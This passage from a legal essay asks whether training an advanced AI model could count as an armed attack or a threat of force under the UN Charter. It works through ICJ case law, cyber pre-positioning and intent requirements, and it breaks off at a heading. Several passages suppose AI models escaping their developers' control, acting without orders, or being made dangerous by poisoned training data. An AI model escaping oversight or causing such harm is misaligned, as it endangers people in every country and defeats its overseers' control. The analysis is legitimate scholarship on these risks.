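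The argument is also strongest in the cases where the other parts of the test are hardest to meet. In the peaceful programme and the unregulated company, disaster could follow without any further decision, but nobody is directing force against another state, and most scholars think a use of force must be intentional. In the declared plan, the state plainly has a hostile purpose, but it still has to decide to use the finished model and could change its mind. In the bid for superiority, the state has not even planned an attack.

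Training a model would qualify as an armed attack if a government built the model to strike a named rival as soon as it was able, connected it to the outside world from the start, and removed the government's own means of stopping it. Starting that training run would be much like launching a slow missile, and few lawyers would insist that the victim wait for its power grid to fail before defending itself.

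## Does having or developing a weapon amount to a threat of force?

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids threats of force as well as force itself. A government that cannot plausibly call its rival's training run an armed attack might therefore call it a threat. This claim is more modest, but if it were correct, the training would be unlawful and the government could take countermeasures. The claim fails for most training runs, because threatening force requires conveying to another state that force may be used against it. A state can build or own something very dangerous without conveying that.

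### What makes a threat

The Charter does not define a threat of force, and the records of its drafting do little to clarify the term. Many lawyers start from the 1963 definition by the British jurist Ian Brownlie, who described a threat as an "express or implied promise by a government of a resort to force" if another state rejects certain demands. An ultimatum is the clearest example. In July 2023 ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, gave the officers who had seized power in Niger a week to restore the elected president, and said it might otherwise use force.

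Later writers defined threats more loosely. Romana Sadurska (1988) paid more attention to the target, describing a threat as an act designed to make another state apprehensive and reduce its real choices. Nikolas Stürchler (2007) also counted some military build-ups and limited military engagements as threats. But he expected a credible threat to grow out of an existing dispute, since a show of strength unrelated to any dispute puts pressure on no particular state. Marco Roscini (2007) defined a threat as a state's explicit or implied promise of future unlawful armed force, which that state can choose whether to carry out.

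In 1991 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international law, proposed the broadest definition of a threat. It covered declarations, shows of force and "any other measures" that gave a government good reason to believe another state was seriously contemplating aggression against it. The Commission dropped the proposal in 1995 because the idea was too vague.

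The Commission's wording offers the best basis for treating training as a threat, since training could be one of the "other measures". Even then, a government would need good reason to believe that its rival was contemplating aggression, and evidence that the rival would soon be capable of it is not enough. Sadurska was describing acts that a state designs to frighten other states and narrow their choices. A rival's superintelligence would certainly have that effect, but a state may train a model for many other reasons.

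### Manoeuvres, arsenals and a drilling rig

In the 1980s the United States held joint military exercises with Honduras near the Nicaraguan border and kept warships off Nicaragua's coasts. Nicaragua told the International Court of Justice that they were meant to intimidate it into accepting American political demands. In paragraph 227 of its 1986 judgment, the Court said it was not satisfied that the manoeuvres, in the circumstances, broke the ban on threatening or using force. It gave hardly any reasons, so the finding is a poor guide to exactly when military activity becomes a threat of force. But the Court required more than exercises and ships, even though the United States was arming rebels against the same government at the time.

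Paragraph 269 bears more directly on AI. American officials had argued that Nicaragua was building up its forces excessively and that this proved its aggressive aims. The Court refused to consider the argument, saying that no rules limit "the level of armaments of a sovereign State" except those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. This precedent counts against a government that wants to treat the size of a rival's AI programme as proof of a plan to dominate.

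Germany's rearmament in the 1930s gave its neighbours grounds for complaint before it attacked them, but this doesn't contradict the Court's view. Germany had accepted limits on its forces in the Treaty of Versailles, so it would have come under the Court's exception. It also demanded territory while it rearmed, and those demands made the arms a threat in the legal sense.

An arbitral tribunal did find a threat in a much smaller incident, in *Guyana v. Suriname* (2007). In June 2000 a Canadian company licensed by Guyana was preparing to drill for oil in waters that both countries claimed. Surinamese naval vessels arrived and told the crew to leave within 12 hours or bear the consequences. The rig left and nobody fired. Suriname called this law enforcement, and the officer in command later said that he would not have used force and had no instructions to do so. The tribunal nevertheless held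 that Suriname had threatened military action in breach of the Charter.

Suriname's short radio message was a threat, although large American exercises were not, because it had a clear recipient, a demand and an implied penalty. The officer's private intentions did not change this, since the crew had every reason to take him seriously.

States can also send such a message without words. In October 1994 the Security Council condemned Iraq for moving troops towards Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded four years earlier. *What Would Happen If States Started Looking at Cyber Operations* (Hollis and van Benthem, 2021) gives the criteria that the international mission investigating the 2008 war in Georgia used to assess this kind of behaviour. The mission looked for military activity that was unusual, suspiciously timed, growing, close to the other state, arranged as if for battle and easy to connect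 with a foreign-policy message. Most of these criteria fit a training run badly. Companies carry out large runs all the time, often in places they chose for cheap electricity, and the computation does not resemble preparation for battle.

A government worried about a rival's AI could fairly object that requiring a clear signal of a threat protects the victim badly. In late 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine, denied that it planned to invade, and argued at the UN that a state may station its forces wherever it likes on its own territory. China agreed, and other governments did not contest the general point. Russia invaded a few weeks later. The Russian build-up at least had a visible target, since the troops were gathering on Ukraine's borders, whereas a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia is not visibly directed at any state.

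### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) is the fullest judicial discussion of weapons and threats. In December 1994, the UN General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law ever permits a state to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Court's answer is a non-binding advisory opinion, but lawyers give it great weight.

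In paragraphs 37 to 50, the Court applied the Charter's rules on force to nuclear weapons as it would to any other weapon. A state that uses nuclear weapons in self-defence must still keep to what is necessary and proportionate. Some governments argued that a nuclear response could never be proportionate, because it would very probably lead to further nuclear exchanges and devastation. The Court declined to estimate that risk and said only that a state considering such a response must bear it in mind.

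States sometimes make it known that they have certain weapons and will use them in response to an attack. According to the Court, this is an unlawful threat if the force the state has in mind would itself be unlawful. A state therefore may not threaten force to gain territory, or to make another state follow or abandon a political or economic course. It may warn that it will use force in lawful self-defence. No government that took part in the case claimed that a state could lawfully threaten force that it would be unlawful to use.

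Some governments went further and argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat. The Court accepted that possession "may indeed justify an inference of preparedness to use them", and that deterrence works only if the intention to use them is credible. But it said that whether this amounts to an unlawful threat depends on the use the owner has in mind. The threat is unlawful if that use would be directed against another state's territory or independence or against the purposes of the UN, or if, although defensive, it would inevitably be unnecessary or disproportionate.

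Possessing a weapon is therefore an unlawful threat only if the owner is prepared to use it and that use would be illegal. The Court said that possession may support an inference that the owner is prepared to use the weapon, but it did not say that possession supports an inference that the use would be illegal.

In paragraph 67, the Court said that it did not intend to pronounce on the policy of deterrence, and noted that many states had followed that policy during much of the Cold War and that some still did. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021), in *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations*, suggest that the judges may have thought a policy of deterrence does convey a threat, which could be lawful or unlawful, or that they may have deliberately avoided the question. The Court also did not consider what a state might do with nuclear weapons inside its own borders, because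 no government had raised the issue.

### What the judges could not agree on

The Court held unanimously that a threat or use of nuclear weapons is unlawful if it breaks Article 2(4) and fails to meet the requirements of Article 51. By eleven votes to three, it found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons as such. By seven votes to seven, with President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote breaking the tie, it held that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but that it could not decide whether doing so would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with "the very survival of a State" at stake.

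Those words do not help a government that fears a rival's superintelligence, even if it believes its survival is at stake. The Court was unsure which weapons a state may use once it is entitled to defend itself, but it expressed no doubt about when that entitlement begins. It linked a state's right to survival with self-defence under Article 51, which requires an armed attack.

The seven judges who voted against this passage had conflicting reasons, which the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) summarizes. Christopher Weeramantry thought that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was illegal in all circumstances, and Abdul Koroma thought their use was always unlawful. Gilbert Guillaume thought that a state could lawfully resort to them as the ultimate means of ensuring its survival, and that the Court had implicitly accepted deterrence. Shigeru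 Oda thought the Court should not have answered the question at all.

Stephen Schwebel, the American vice-president of the Court, wrote that a threat of possible use "inheres" in the deployment of nuclear weapons, which is close to what opponents of these weapons were arguing. But he thought such a threat could be lawful, and even desirable. His example was the Gulf War of 1991, in which a warning that Iraq took to be nuclear may have deterred it from using chemical and biological weapons against coalition troops. On Schwebel's view, even if a deployed AI model threatens other states, one would still have to ask whether the threatened use would be unlawful.

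Two judges in the majority disliked the Court's attention to deterrence. Shi Jiuyong said that deterrence was a policy of some powerful states, which make up a small part of the international community, and that it had no value in forming customary law on the use of nuclear weapons. Luigi Ferrari Bravo also said it had no legal value. He came closest to condemning possession itself, because he thought that the General Assembly's very first resolution, in 1946, had declared the presence of nuclear weapons in arsenals unlawful. Even if possession is unlawful, it is not always a threat. A state that hides a stock of nerve gas in breach of a treaty is acting illegally, but it has not threatened anyone who does not know about the gas.

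Governments still disagree about whether possessing nuclear weapons amounts to a threat of force. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg acknowledge that some see possession as an implied threat to use the weapons at some unknown time in unspecified circumstances, but they reject this view. They argue that a threat must be directed at a particular state or group of states, so a state does not make one merely by acquiring a nuclear capability or by maintaining a deterrent against the world in general. They add that the opposing view cannot be settled custom, because nuclear-armed states and the allies they protect reject it. Those states have an interest in the question, but custom depends on what states accept, and it is difficult to claim a general practice without their agreement.

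### How far the comparison with AI goes

A nuclear deterrent works only if rivals know about it, so governments test missiles in public and publish doctrines about when they would fire them. A court can examine those tests and doctrines for a message. A training run may not be meant to send one. A company may announce a run to impress investors, and a state may conceal one so that nobody steals the result. Rivals who discover a secret run will probably find it more alarming than an announced one, but it is harder to call a threat because the state was trying not to communicate.

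This result is odd if the rule exists to reduce danger. It makes more sense if the rule exists to stop states from extorting concessions, since a government cannot give in to a demand it has never received.

The Court's inference from possession to preparedness is also weaker for AI. A warhead has almost no purpose except to explode, so anyone who keeps one has presumably thought about using it. Most of what a large model does is civilian, and the computers that trained it may later serve hospitals and banks. A uranium enrichment plant is therefore a closer comparison than a warhead. It can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs, and no one can tell from the building alone which its owner wants.

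If an AI model did have a military purpose, its owner might be able to show that the purpose was lawful more easily than a nuclear-armed state could. The judges thought nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the laws of war, largely because they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but a model that disabled an invader's radar might kill nobody. A state that trained a model for that kind of defence would be preparing for something the Charter allows, even if the model could also be used to attack.

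AI looks worse than a warhead in one respect, because a model might act without an order, while a warhead stays in its silo until somebody fires it. Buchan gives several reasons why AI systems do things their developers did not intend: the training data may be poor, the system may meet conditions it never met in training, and it may go on learning after its release. Outsiders may also trick it. These are good reasons to fear a capable model, but they make it less like a threat in the legal sense. Buchan regards it as clear that a state threatens force only if it manifests an intention to use it. Roscini's definition also requires that the state be able to choose whether the harm happens. A government that admits it may lose control of a model is warning of an accident rather than threatening force.

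A reckless government could try to exploit such a danger by telling its neighbours that it will go on training an unsafe model until they lift sanctions, although the result might kill people in every country, including its own. The American strategist Thomas Schelling called a similar nuclear tactic "the threat that leaves something to chance". The government's statement resembles a threat as Brownlie understood it, because it attaches a demand to a promise of harm. But it would be a threat of force only if a disaster that nobody directs can be a use of force, and most scholars think that force has to be intentional.

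States have also signed many treaties on nuclear weapons, agreeing to keep them out of Latin America and the South Pacific, to restrict tests and, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, to stop most countries from acquiring them. The International Court of Justice thought that these treaties might foreshadow a general ban on using nuclear weapons but did not create one. No comparable treaty limits the training of AI models. The principle in paragraph 269 of the Nicaragua judgment, that a state's armaments are limited only by rules it has accepted, therefore applies to AI almost without qualification.

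The nuclear treaties also suggest that states do not regard possession as a threat in itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left five countries with nuclear weapons, and states would have been strange to sign it if they thought every nuclear arsenal broke Article 2(4). Even the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, has separate clauses banning possession and threats of use.

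The scale of the danger does not change this. In 1996 the judges accepted that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation and the entire ecosystem of the planet, and that nobody could contain their effects in space or time. People who fear superintelligence describe it in similar terms. The judges took these dangers into account when they considered the use of nuclear weapons, but they still said that whether possession was a threat depended on how the owner intended to use them.

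A court might, however, be more willing to examine a policy of AI deterrence on its merits, which could count against the state relying on it. The Court was cautious about nuclear deterrence partly because powerful states had practised it for decades. No state has a similar record of deterring others with superintelligence, so a court would have less established practice to respect.

### Malware placed in advance

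Some lawyers think a state can threaten force by hiding code in a rival state's network or system. *Cyber-rattling* (Skingsley 2024) calls this pre-positioning, and defines its purpose as allowing hostile cyber activity later if required. Pre-positioned code seems a better analogy for a dangerous AI model than a warhead, since the code and the model are both software that might do harm later.

Hollis and van Benthem begin with the SolarWinds operation of 2020, in which hackers inserted a back door into widely used network software. The back door let them disable services and restart machines as well as copy data. It potentially exposed 18,000 users, although public reports identified harm to only a few hundred. The evidence pointed to spying rather than planned destruction. But spies and saboteurs often need the same access, so a victim that finds an intruder in the controls of a water plant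 cannot easily tell whether the intruder plans to spy or to cause damage.

Hollis and van Benthem argue that lawyers should ask more often whether a cyber operation is an implied threat. They note that hostile code is already inside the victim's systems, whereas foreign troops on manoeuvres usually stay outside its borders. They do not claim that every back door is a threat, and they accept that merely acquiring weapons may not be one. Buchan does not count planted software as a use of force, but he too allows that it may be a threat.

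The difficulty with their argument is that intruders normally try to stay hidden. The *Tallinn Manual* describes a cyber operation as a threat when a state uses it to communicate one, and a state that meant its code to stay hidden was not communicating anything. If the code is discovered, it may be excellent evidence of what the state was planning, but that does not make it a threat. The answer could change if a state let its rival find the code during a dispute, to show it what might happen if it refused to back down.

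Delerue (2014), in *Cyber Operations and the Prohibition of the Threat of Force*, observed that no state or international organisation had yet called any cyber operation a threat or use of force. Canada said in 2022 that the ban on threats applies in cyberspace, a statement of principle that accused nobody. Its position is among those collected in *Use of force*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia.

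Even if Hollis and van Benthem are right about malware, their reasoning does not extend to ordinary training. The potential victim is obvious when code is in the control room of a particular country's power grid, but a model on its developer's own computers has not entered anyone else's systems and could be used anywhere or not at all. If the developer's government later used the model to plant code abroad, lawyers could examine that operation as a possible threat without deciding whether the training had been one.

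### The declared plan and the bid for superiority

In the declared plan, a state announces that it will use its model to disarm a named rival. This is very probably an unlawful threat. Brownlie might have hesitated to call it one, because the state makes no demand that the rival could satisfy. But Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg argue that a threat doesn't require a demand, and they seem right. It would be perverse to excuse a government that promised to attack its neighbour simply because it made no demand.

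The threatened operation would also be grave enough to be an armed attack. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg would treat a cyber operation that disabled a state's nuclear command network as an armed attack, even if it destroyed nothing. In one of their examples, which is close to the declared plan, a government reveals that it has acquired a nuclear weapon and intends to use it against a named state unless that state meets its demands. They call this an unlawful threat, although they think acquiring the weapon would not have been one.

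The state could argue that it would use the model only if the rival attacked first. That would make the announcement a lawful warning, provided that the planned response was necessary and proportionate, but it is not what the state announced. The state could also argue that nobody could feel threatened by a model that did not yet exist. Experts disagree about threats that a state plainly cannot carry out, but this state is visibly building the means, and other governments have good evidence that the model will work. This second argument gets stronger the longer the training still has to run, because a plan for the distant future puts less pressure on the rival today.

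The breach here is the announcement. Training makes it believable, as tanks at the border make an ultimatum believable, but the same training without the announcement would not be a threat. If the state convincingly withdrew the announcement, it would have a strong argument that it could continue training.

In the bid for superiority, the state wants a lasting military lead but has addressed no demand or warning to anyone. Its rivals may make concessions simply because they expect it to win. In Sadurska's terms, their choices have narrowed, and the leading state may welcome that. But weaker states adapt to stronger ones all the time, and the Court's statement about armaments leaves little room to call superiority itself a threat.

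That could change quickly once the model worked. Suppose the leading state tells a rival that it can now find every one of the rival's submarines, and that the rival would be wise to give up its claim to some islands. The rival would understand this as a threat of force, even though the state did not mention force. Like the order to the drilling rig, the statement links a demand in a dispute to a capability that the rival has reason to fear. The state would have made the threat by using its new capability in the negotiation, after the training was over.

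### What a threatened state may do

The other state's unlawful threat would not give even the rival in the declared plan the right to bomb the data centre. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg would allow a state that had suffered a lesser use of force to take only countermeasures. A state that has only been threatened can hardly be entitled to more. The broader American view of armed attack would not change this, because it still requires somebody to have used force.

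The rival could go to the Security Council, demand that the other state withdraw the threat, or suspend obligations it owed to that state, for example under a trade agreement. If it signed a treaty because of the threat, the treaty would be void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. In practice the consequences are often slight. For example, the tribunal in *Guyana v. Suriname* refused to award Guyana compensation for Suriname's threat.

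Under the 1996 opinion, the rival could also lawfully warn that it would respond with force if the other state attacked, so long as the threatened response was necessary and proportionate. It could not lawfully say that it would bomb the data centre unless the training stopped, which is roughly the threat that supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction want governments to make.

A government that accepts self-defence against imminent attacks could still use the announcement as evidence that its rival meant to attack, but it would also have to show that the attack was close.

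## Must the attacking state intend harm?

Nobody in the peaceful programme intends harm. If an armed attack requires hostile intent, a disaster caused by the programme would not be one, even if it killed millions, and other governments could hardly treat the training as the start of an attack. Most scholars who have considered the question think force must be intentional to break the Charter's ban. The Charter does not address this, and some lawyers now argue that intention is irrelevant, partly because AI can do harm that nobody chose.

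### The Oil Platforms judgment

The main judicial authority is the International Court of Justice's *Oil Platforms* judgment (2003), which concerned two American attacks on Iranian oil installations during the Iran–Iraq war. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later the US Navy wrecked two Iranian oil platforms. The following April a mine damaged an American warship, and the navy attacked two more oil complexes. The United States claimed self-defence, so the Court had to decide whether Iran had carried out an armed attack on it.

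The Court was not satisfied that Iran had fired the missile. In paragraph 64 it assumed, for the sake of argument, that Iran was responsible for this and several other incidents, but concluded that even together they would not have been an armed attack on the United States. This was partly because the missile had allegedly come from more than 100 kilometres away, so nobody could have aimed it at that particular ship. Another reason was that the United States had not shown that whoever laid the mine that struck another tanker, the *Bridgeton*, had "the specific intention of harming that ship, or other United States vessels".

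Some lawyers read this as a rule that an attacker must mean to attack the state claiming self-defence. Green, in *Self-Defence*, thinks this is the most logical reading, although he believes the Court was wrong. He reasons that the Court was already assuming Iran was responsible, so it cannot have mentioned aim merely to cast doubt on who had fired. He also points to the Nicaragua judgment, where the Court found it hard to say whether raids into Honduras and Costa Rica were armed attacks, partly because it knew so little about their "possible motivations".

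The passage can also be read as a finding about evidence. The United States had the burden of proof, and paragraph 51 lists what it had to prove: that Iran was responsible for attacks on it, that those attacks were grave enough to be armed attacks, that the American response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets. The list does not include intention. The United States also alleged that Iran had meant its mines to sink American vessels, but the Court made no finding on that when it considered the damaged warship. It asked who had laid the mine, and found the evidence against Iran "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

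Neither reading explains the whole judgment. Paragraph 64 makes most sense if the Court was asking whether anybody had attacked the United States in particular. Ships from many countries used the Gulf, and a mine would sink whichever came along first. Proof that an attack was aimed at the United States would have identified it as the victim, although the American flag on the *Sea Isle City* arguably did that already. When a weapon hits a country's territory, there is seldom doubt about which state is the victim. The judgment therefore gives only limited support to the argument that a model could disable a country's power grid without this being an attack on that country, if nobody had aimed the model at it.

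Green objects, among other things, that a rule requiring the attacker to aim at a particular state would reward indiscriminate violence. Suppose a state secretly mines an international shipping lane and a foreign vessel sinks. The minelayer has used force unlawfully, but if it did not care whose ship it sank, the victim could not lawfully defend itself under this rule. The rule would also protect a state that deliberately released a self-spreading model without caring whose networks it destroyed.

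This is a good reason not to require that the attacker choose its victim, but a weaker one for ignoring intention altogether, since the minelayer in Green's example laid its mines on purpose. Green has other arguments for ignoring it. One is that a state is an abstract entity, so outsiders can at best infer its intentions from its actions. Another, perhaps the most important in his view, is that a requirement of specific intent has no basis in treaties or custom. No treaty on self-defence mentions the attacker's intention, and governments seldom treat motives as legally decisive. In 1958, for example, the Soviet Union accused the United States of intervening in Lebanon for the sake of oil companies, but its legal argument against the American claim of self-defence was that nobody had attacked Lebanon.

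### Three kinds of intent

Lawyers who require intent do not all mean the same thing by it. Buchan separates three possibilities:

- Specific intent: the state means to hit a particular target in another state, and hits it.
- Hostile intent: the state means to use force against a particular state, even if it hits the wrong target there.
- General intent: the state means to use force against somebody, and is responsible wherever that force lands.

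Nobody has yet used force in any of the four cases, so one can apply these tests only to the harm that other governments fear.

If the state in the declared plan used its finished model to disable the rival's nuclear command network, it would have all three kinds of intent. If the model missed that network and shut down the rival's hospitals, the state would lack specific intent but still have hostile intent. If the model spread to a neutral country and did damage there, the state would be responsible to that country for a use of force only under a rule of general intent.

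In the bid for superiority, the state intends to become able to attack, which is different from intending to attack. If its leaders later ordered a strike, the state would intend to attack only from then on. If the model escaped during testing and damaged a rival's networks, the state would not meet any of the three tests, however much it had wanted a military lead.

The peaceful programme doesn't meet the intent requirements either, even if it ends in catastrophe. Buchan gives a close parallel in which a technical fault launches a missile that hits another country. Nobody meant to use force, so the case wouldn't meet even a requirement of general intent.

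Buchan notes that a state can have hostile intent even if it did not want forcible effects, provided its operation was virtually certain to cause them in the ordinary course of events. Lawyers call this oblique intent. A government that knew its model would almost certainly escape and wreck other countries' power grids could not excuse itself by saying that it had only wanted new medicines. But a ten per cent chance of disaster falls far short of virtual certainty. The intentions that count are those of the people running the programme, and they are rarely the experts who think disaster almost certain.

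### The arguments for hostile intent

Most scholars who specify a kind of intent choose hostile intent. Buchan challenges the arguments of three of them, Olivier Corten, Christian Henderson and Erin Pobjie. He thinks a state can break the ban on force without intending to and without being negligent.

One argument for requiring hostile intent starts from the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". A state can hardly pursue a policy of war by accident, so a breach of the pact required hostile intent. Pobjie sees the Charter's idea of force as in many ways a continuation of the pact's idea of war, which suggests that the requirement carried over. Buchan replies that the two texts have different aims, and that the Charter forbids much more than the pact did. He seems right, because the pact's narrow wording was a known weakness. Japan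 occupied Manchuria in 1931 without declaring war, which showed how easily a government could exploit a ban that referred only to war. The Charter's drafters chose the broader word "force", and it would be strange to narrow it by reading the pact's intent requirement into it.

Henderson draws a comparison with the rule against intervention, which forbids coercion, and says that "unintentional coercion" would be something of a misnomer. The Court said in the Nicaragua case that coercion is particularly obvious when a state intervenes by force. If the use of force is one kind of intervention, it must be intentional as well. Corten similarly assumes that a state using force wants to make another state do something or refrain from something.

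Buchan accepts that the two rules have a common origin but thinks they have since separated, so that one now forbids coercion and the other violence. Force is often coercive, but it need not be. A state that destroys a neighbour's radar station may want nothing from the neighbour except the station's destruction. A bomb that falls in the wrong country injures people there without pressuring their government to do anything.

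Another argument for requiring intent is that Article 2(4) bans the threat and the use of force in the same phrase. A threat must convey an intention to use force, and Pobjie reasons that if the two bans are read together, the use of force may require a similar intention. Buchan answers that each ban still has its own content. His answer is persuasive, because force injures people whether or not it communicates anything to them.

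None of these three arguments settles the matter. Buchan defends his own view on more practical grounds. If force had to be intentional, he argues, states that use AI would escape responsibility for a large class of violence, and victims would have to prove what another government had intended. In one of his examples, which is fairly close to the peaceful programme, a state installs an AI system to defend its own computer networks, and the system malfunctions and attacks computers in another country. Buchan sees no good reason for that country to lose the protection of Article 2(4) just because nobody intended the attack.

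He also relies on governments' statements about cyber operations, none of which makes intention or negligence a requirement. Australia and New Zealand use the phrase "intended or reasonably expected", which would be odd if only intended effects counted. But a government may not mention intention and still consider it necessary, and the United States has listed intent among the factors it considers. The statements weaken the claim that states require hostile intent, but they do not show that states have agreed it is unnecessary.

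### From unlawful force to an armed attack

Buchan is writing about Article 2(4), but a government that wants to fight back must rely on Article 51. One could hold that an accident violates Article 2(4) but that only a deliberate attack gives the victim a right of self-defence. Tom Ruys, a leading writer on armed attack, found no express authority for requiring intent under Article 2(4), but he does require it for an armed attack, as do Yoram Dinstein and Corten.

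Katie Johnston disagrees with them in her contribution to International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). She argues that the definition of an armed attack contains no subjective element, such as fault or intention. As she understands the law on resorting to force, how or why somebody decided to use force is irrelevant. It therefore makes no difference whether a person or an AI system started an attack, or whether either was mistaken.

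Johnston's position would remove an obstacle for a state that had suffered unintended harm from another state's AI, but it gives no other support for treating AI as a special case. She does not think that using AI can by itself make an attack more or less grave. She leaves many of the difficulties AI creates to other rules, especially those on when conduct is attributable to a state, and would not change the meaning of armed attack to address them.

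Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, makes a similar argument about cyber operations. He says the Court in the Nicaragua case judged armed attacks by their scale and effects rather than by the intentions behind them. This overstates the judgment, since the Court did treat the possible motivations behind the border raids as relevant. Marques is more persuasive when he argues that machine-learning systems may cause harm through interactions that even their developers cannot reconstruct, and that a court looking for the intention behind such harm might find there was none.

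### When states use force by mistake

Supporters of a hostile intent requirement also point to the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The aircrew had used outdated maps. China condemned a gross violation of its sovereignty but did not specifically accuse the United States of breaking the ban on force. Some scholars conclude this was because the United States had meant to bomb Yugoslavia, not China.

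Buchan reads the Security Council debate differently. China said that NATO had to take responsibility "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said that the bombing violated the Charter. He admits that the three states might have had negligence in mind, since the CIA had revised the map in 1997 and 1998 without noticing that the embassy had moved in 1996. But he thinks it more likely that they considered the bombing unlawful regardless of fault.

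Iran argued slightly differently after the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for a fighter jet. Iran insisted that the crew had deliberately fired at a civilian aircraft, and argued that even if it was a mistake, one so negligent would be no less unlawful.

In both incidents somebody decided to fire a weapon, and the mistake was about what it would hit. That makes them poor tests for the peaceful programme, in which nobody decides to use force. India's missile launch of March 2022 is a better test. On 9 March an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile flew about 125 kilometres into Pakistan and damaged a wall in a residential area, but nobody was hurt. India acknowledged the launch two days later. It blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable",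 according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). An Indian inquiry later blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap*.

Pakistan rejected India's explanation as "simplistic" but did not respond with force. Its foreign minister wrote to the president of the Security Council to complain of a "blatant violation" of Pakistani airspace and demand a joint investigation, according to APP's *Pakistan urges UNSC to push India to hold joint probe*. Pakistan's Press Information Department asked about India's safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches in *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022). A year later, Pakistan's Foreign Office accused India of violating the UN Charter and praised Pakistan's own "exemplary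 restraint", The News International reported. The United States said it had no reason to think the launch was "anything other than an accident", according to Deccan Herald.

Pakistan's complaint about the Charter fits Buchan's view that a state can break the ban on force without meaning to. Pakistan may have mentioned its restraint because it thought it could lawfully have done more, but governments often praise their own restraint without making a legal point. The incident is weak evidence about armed attack because one broken wall would fall far short of the required gravity even if India had fired on purpose. Pakistan's government waited two days for an explanation, but it might not have done so if the missile had carried a warhead and destroyed part of a city.

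After a single accident, a state would also struggle to show that force in self-defence was necessary. Once a stray missile has landed, there is nothing left to repel, and firing one back would be an armed reprisal, which the law forbids. An escaped AI model, however, might go on doing damage for weeks, and force against the computers running it might be the only way to stop it. If Johnston is right, the victim state would not have to show that anybody had wanted the damage.

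### How careful a state must be

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has considered what care a state owes when its AI starts using force by mistake. In one of her scenarios, a state deploys armed underwater drones to respond to attacks. Two foreign warships pass lawfully through its waters, and the drones misclassify the passage as the start of an attack and sink both ships.

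On a strict view, the state has broken the law because nobody was attacking it. The alternative view excuses the mistake if it was honest and reasonable. There is little state practice on the question. After the *Vincennes* incident, the United States suggested that a factual mistake might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to agree. Deeks tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way.

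For AI systems that can use force, Deeks takes this to mean good training data, realistic testing and a thorough legal review. She would also expect very high confidence in how the system performs, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against other autonomous systems. If governments think reasonableness does not require this much, she proposes that they adopt a higher standard, which she calls "abundance of caution". The state that deployed the drones would have to show that its error was reasonable. Deeks doubts that it could meet the higher standard, because sufficiently rigorous testing should have exposed the fault.

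Buchan would be stricter with a careful state. He limits responsibility through causation, asking whether a reasonable state would have foreseen the harm. Under this test, a state can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The difference could matter a great deal for advanced AI, because a developer might test a model thoroughly and still know that it might escape.

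Both, however, are writing about systems that a state has put into operation. Deeks's drones had authority to fire, whereas the peaceful programme's developers have given their model none. Her standard is more immediately relevant to a government thinking of bombing a data centre, since that government might wrongly believe that an attack was about to begin. Marko Milanovic, on whose work Deeks draws, suggests excusing honest and reasonable mistakes only in on-the-spot reactions that leave no time for deliberation. A training run can last for months, which gives other governments plenty of time to check their evidence. The Court also said in *Oil Platforms* that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves a state no measure of discretion.

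In another of Deeks's scenarios, one state corrupts the data that another uses to train its drones, and the drones then fire on a third country's cruise ship and naval operations centre. She thinks few lawyers would call corrupting the data a use of force in itself. But if the saboteur could foresee that the drones might open fire, there is a stronger argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against the third country. This should worry supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because a government that quietly degraded a rival's training run, and so made the finished model more dangerous, could face the same accusation even if it never wanted to hurt anyone.

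### Training without an intent requirement

If Buchan and Johnston are right, a state whose peaceful programme ended in disaster could not excuse itself simply by saying that nobody intended it. That would be an important departure from the view most scholars hold. But the training itself would still not be an armed attack, because both writers are concerned with force that has had effects. In Buchan's example of the defensive system that goes wrong, the use of force occurs when the system attacks foreign computers. He does not suggest that it occurred earlier, when engineers trained the system.

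A government that wanted to strike a data centre might respond that catastrophe was foreseeable from the start. Buchan says that states should not deploy AI systems unless they are reasonably confident how those systems will behave, and that a state that deploys them without that confidence should be responsible for "any resulting forcible effects". But Buchan uses foreseeability to decide whether a state is responsible for harm that has already occurred.

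In the case of the declared plan, the state has a hostile purpose but has not used force. If the definition of an armed attack does not include intention, the state's announcement can be evidence only that an attack is coming, not that one has taken place. The peaceful programme offers no such evidence, so a government that expected an attack would have to predict how an unfinished model would behave.

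## Who is attacked, and by whom, when the danger is loss of control?

Even if an armed attack need not be intentional, a government that wants to stop the peaceful programme or the unregulated company has to say who is attacking whom. That is obvious in most wars but less clear here, because a model that escapes from its developers may harm every country at once, including their own, perhaps without any government having wanted or ordered it.

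### Every state a victim, or none

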